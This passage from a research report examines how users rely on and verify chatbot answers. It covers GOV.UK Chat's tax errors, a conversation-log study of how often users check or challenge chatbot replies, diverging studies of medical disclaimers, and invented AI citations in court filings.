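GDS may already have data on how often people opened the links, because its researchers analyzed 4,764 user journeys in the website pilot. They also gave 99 people five timed tasks each. GDS could measure how often people follow the chatbot's mistakes by setting similar tasks in which some answers are known to be wrong.

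### Tax answers after the launch

The government officially launched GOV.UK Chat in its app in May 2026, after a soft launch in March. That month, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, asked it a series of common tax questions. Three of the answers appear in LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026):

- Asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return, the chatbot correctly answered that this was below the £10,000 threshold. It added that other factors could still require a return.
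- Asked about giving a house to a sister, it wrongly answered that no capital gains tax would arise. It left out the rule that the tax system generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value.
- Asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to give back a winter fuel payment, it answered "No." This is right only if the person's total taxable income does not exceed £35,000, and the question mentioned only the pension.

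The chatbot then suggested checking the income threshold and linked to the right guidance, but LITRG worries that people will stop reading after the first line. In the study of AI-generated personas, notices about missing data seemed to work less well when the reply also contained a confident opinion, which suggests that the concern is realistic. It would be safer to begin with the condition ("Only if your total income is above £35,000") than to add it after a definite "No."

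LITRG found lower accuracy than GDS's 90%, but it tested fewer questions, all about tax, and did not publish a score. It also tested only the chatbot, so its results do not show how many users would have read on, opened the guidance or acted on the wrong answer.

### How often people question a chatbot's answers

Records of conversations with general chatbots show what users do when no researcher has given them a task. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 489,283 chatbot answers from 2023 to 2025, each paired with the user's next message. The data came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations with several chatbots, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who had opted in.

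A language model classified users' replies as checking (asking the chatbot for evidence or confirmation), challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction) or accepting (carrying on without doing either). Of the 368,644 replies to a verifiable claim or recommendation, 28.7% were checking or challenging.

How often users checked or challenged such replies varied widely between conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users did so at least 71% of the time. This much questioning was more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

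Users were more likely to check or challenge answers that contained a disclaimer. After adjustment for topic, model, answer length and other factors, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.47 times as high with a disclaimer as without one, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.67 times as high. When answers expressed uncertainty, these ratios were only 1.10 and 1.04 times as high as when they did not.

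These associations do not show that disclaimers make people more careful. A chatbot may add disclaimers mainly to difficult or sensitive answers, which users would have questioned anyway. Refusals were even more strongly associated with users challenging the chatbot (2.09), perhaps because users argued when they did not get what they asked for.

The 28.7% also does not measure verification as defined earlier, because asking "Are you sure?" only produces another answer from the same system. The logs do not record web searches or clicks on links. If a user looks up an answer, finds it is right and continues the conversation, the log shows only acceptance.

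Biswas and Lin also had to leave out answers that received no reply. If the parking chatbot tells a resident that her fee is $40, she may pay it at once or check the city's price list. Either way, the conversation may end there, so the log may not show whether she relied on the answer or verified it.

The study cannot measure over-reliance because the researchers did not determine which answers were right. The labels are also uncertain. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels, but nobody measured how many cases the model had missed.

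Logs are better at showing what chatbots display. About 32% of the answers seemed to refer to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because only about two thirds of the references in a small sample were genuine and the records may have lost some links. Still, many answers seem to have mentioned a source without linking to it.

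### Disclaimers in health answers

Two studies appear to disagree about how often general chatbots mention their limits when answering health questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that disclaimers had nearly disappeared. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) found a disclaimer or a referral to a professional in almost every answer, and the advice was more explicit for more urgent problems.

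| | Sharma and colleagues | Reis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 17, released from 2022 to 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 |
| Date of the test | February to April 2025 | July 2025 |
| Prompts | 500 common online health questions, including questions about drugs and test results | 227 messages that patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms |
| What counted | A statement that the model is not a medical professional or cannot replace one | Such a statement, or advice to see a professional |
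| "See your doctor" on its own | Did not count | Counted, and scored higher than a statement of limits |
| Result | 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 0.97% from the 2025 models | More than 99% of answers |

The definitions probably explain much of the difference. Grok 3, which was in both studies, gave no disclaimers by the narrow definition, yet 89% of its answers in the other study clearly advised seeing a professional. The prompts matter too, because someone describing an undiagnosed symptom needs a doctor more than someone looking up a drug interaction.

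The finding about urgency mainly concerns referrals. Reis and colleagues scored each answer only by the highest category it reached, on a scale from no disclaimer to urgent referral. An answer that told someone to go to the emergency room therefore got the same score whether or not it also mentioned the chatbot's limits. Sharma and colleagues found statements about the chatbot's limits in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies, compared with 14.1% of answers about managing symptoms. Both findings can be true if chatbots send people with urgent problems to a doctor without describing their own limits.

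Sharma and colleagues applied the same definition to every model, so the decline they found is not just a matter of definition. Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. The yearly averages are less reliable because GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, and in 2024, when the average was 7.5%, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a rate of 57.2%.

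They also tested medical images, and reported that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. Averaging the four 2025 models equally gives about 10%, still a decline, but a smaller one.

The disclaimer rate also depended heavily on the task in other studies. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, GPT-4o gave a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays, under a definition similar to the narrow one. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain, the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave a disclaimer in every answer to a written question but in none of its answers about images.

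Users are not necessarily worse off when chatbots make fewer statements such as "I am not a doctor". In the experiment with voice assistants, a sentence that mentioned a doctor made people more likely to plan to contact one, and referrals also mention doctors. But neither study of health answers observed users or checked whether the medical advice was right, so they cannot show whether the missing disclaimers would have prevented harm.

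*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional cases to test whether disclaimers appear more often with risky answers. Across the cases, how often DeepSeek R1's answers contained a disclaimer had almost no linear correlation with how often they were potentially harmful.

### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings are a rare public record of people who relied on wrong AI output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

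Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects such cases in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Blanchard and colleagues cite its count of 1,434 cases on May 14, 2026. By late November it contained 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

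Some lawyers still submit invented citations, even though lawyers should be among the users most likely to check. They have a professional duty to do so, a free online tool can show whether a cited case exists, and the problem has been notorious since 2023. Publicity and an easy check therefore don't guarantee that people will verify an answer.

A lawyer who confirms only that a cited case exists can also miss errors. Hicks points out that AI can cite a real case for a point the case does not make, or rely on a decision that a court has since overturned.

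The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models and tools. But part of the fall may be due to a delay in recording cases. Robert's figures imply that 1,406 of the cases now listed date from before April 2026. The database contained 1,455 cases on May 17, which leaves only 49 for the first half of the second quarter. Since the full quarter now has 435, many cases were probably added later, and the most recent counts may still rise.

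Blanchard and colleagues take the database to suggest that awareness and general warnings may not be enough when checking is optional or burdensome. That is reasonable, but the cases cannot show how well warnings work. The database includes only filings in which a court noticed the problem and, in most cases, found that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out false citations that lawyers caught in time and those that nobody noticed. There is also no count of all filings prepared with AI. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

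Even a complete list of failures would not show whether warnings work. A total of 2,334 cases would be consistent with warnings having no effect, or with their having prevented two thirds of about 7,000 cases. A legal research service could test the effect by showing a warning to a random half of its users and comparing how many false citations each half leaves in its drafts.
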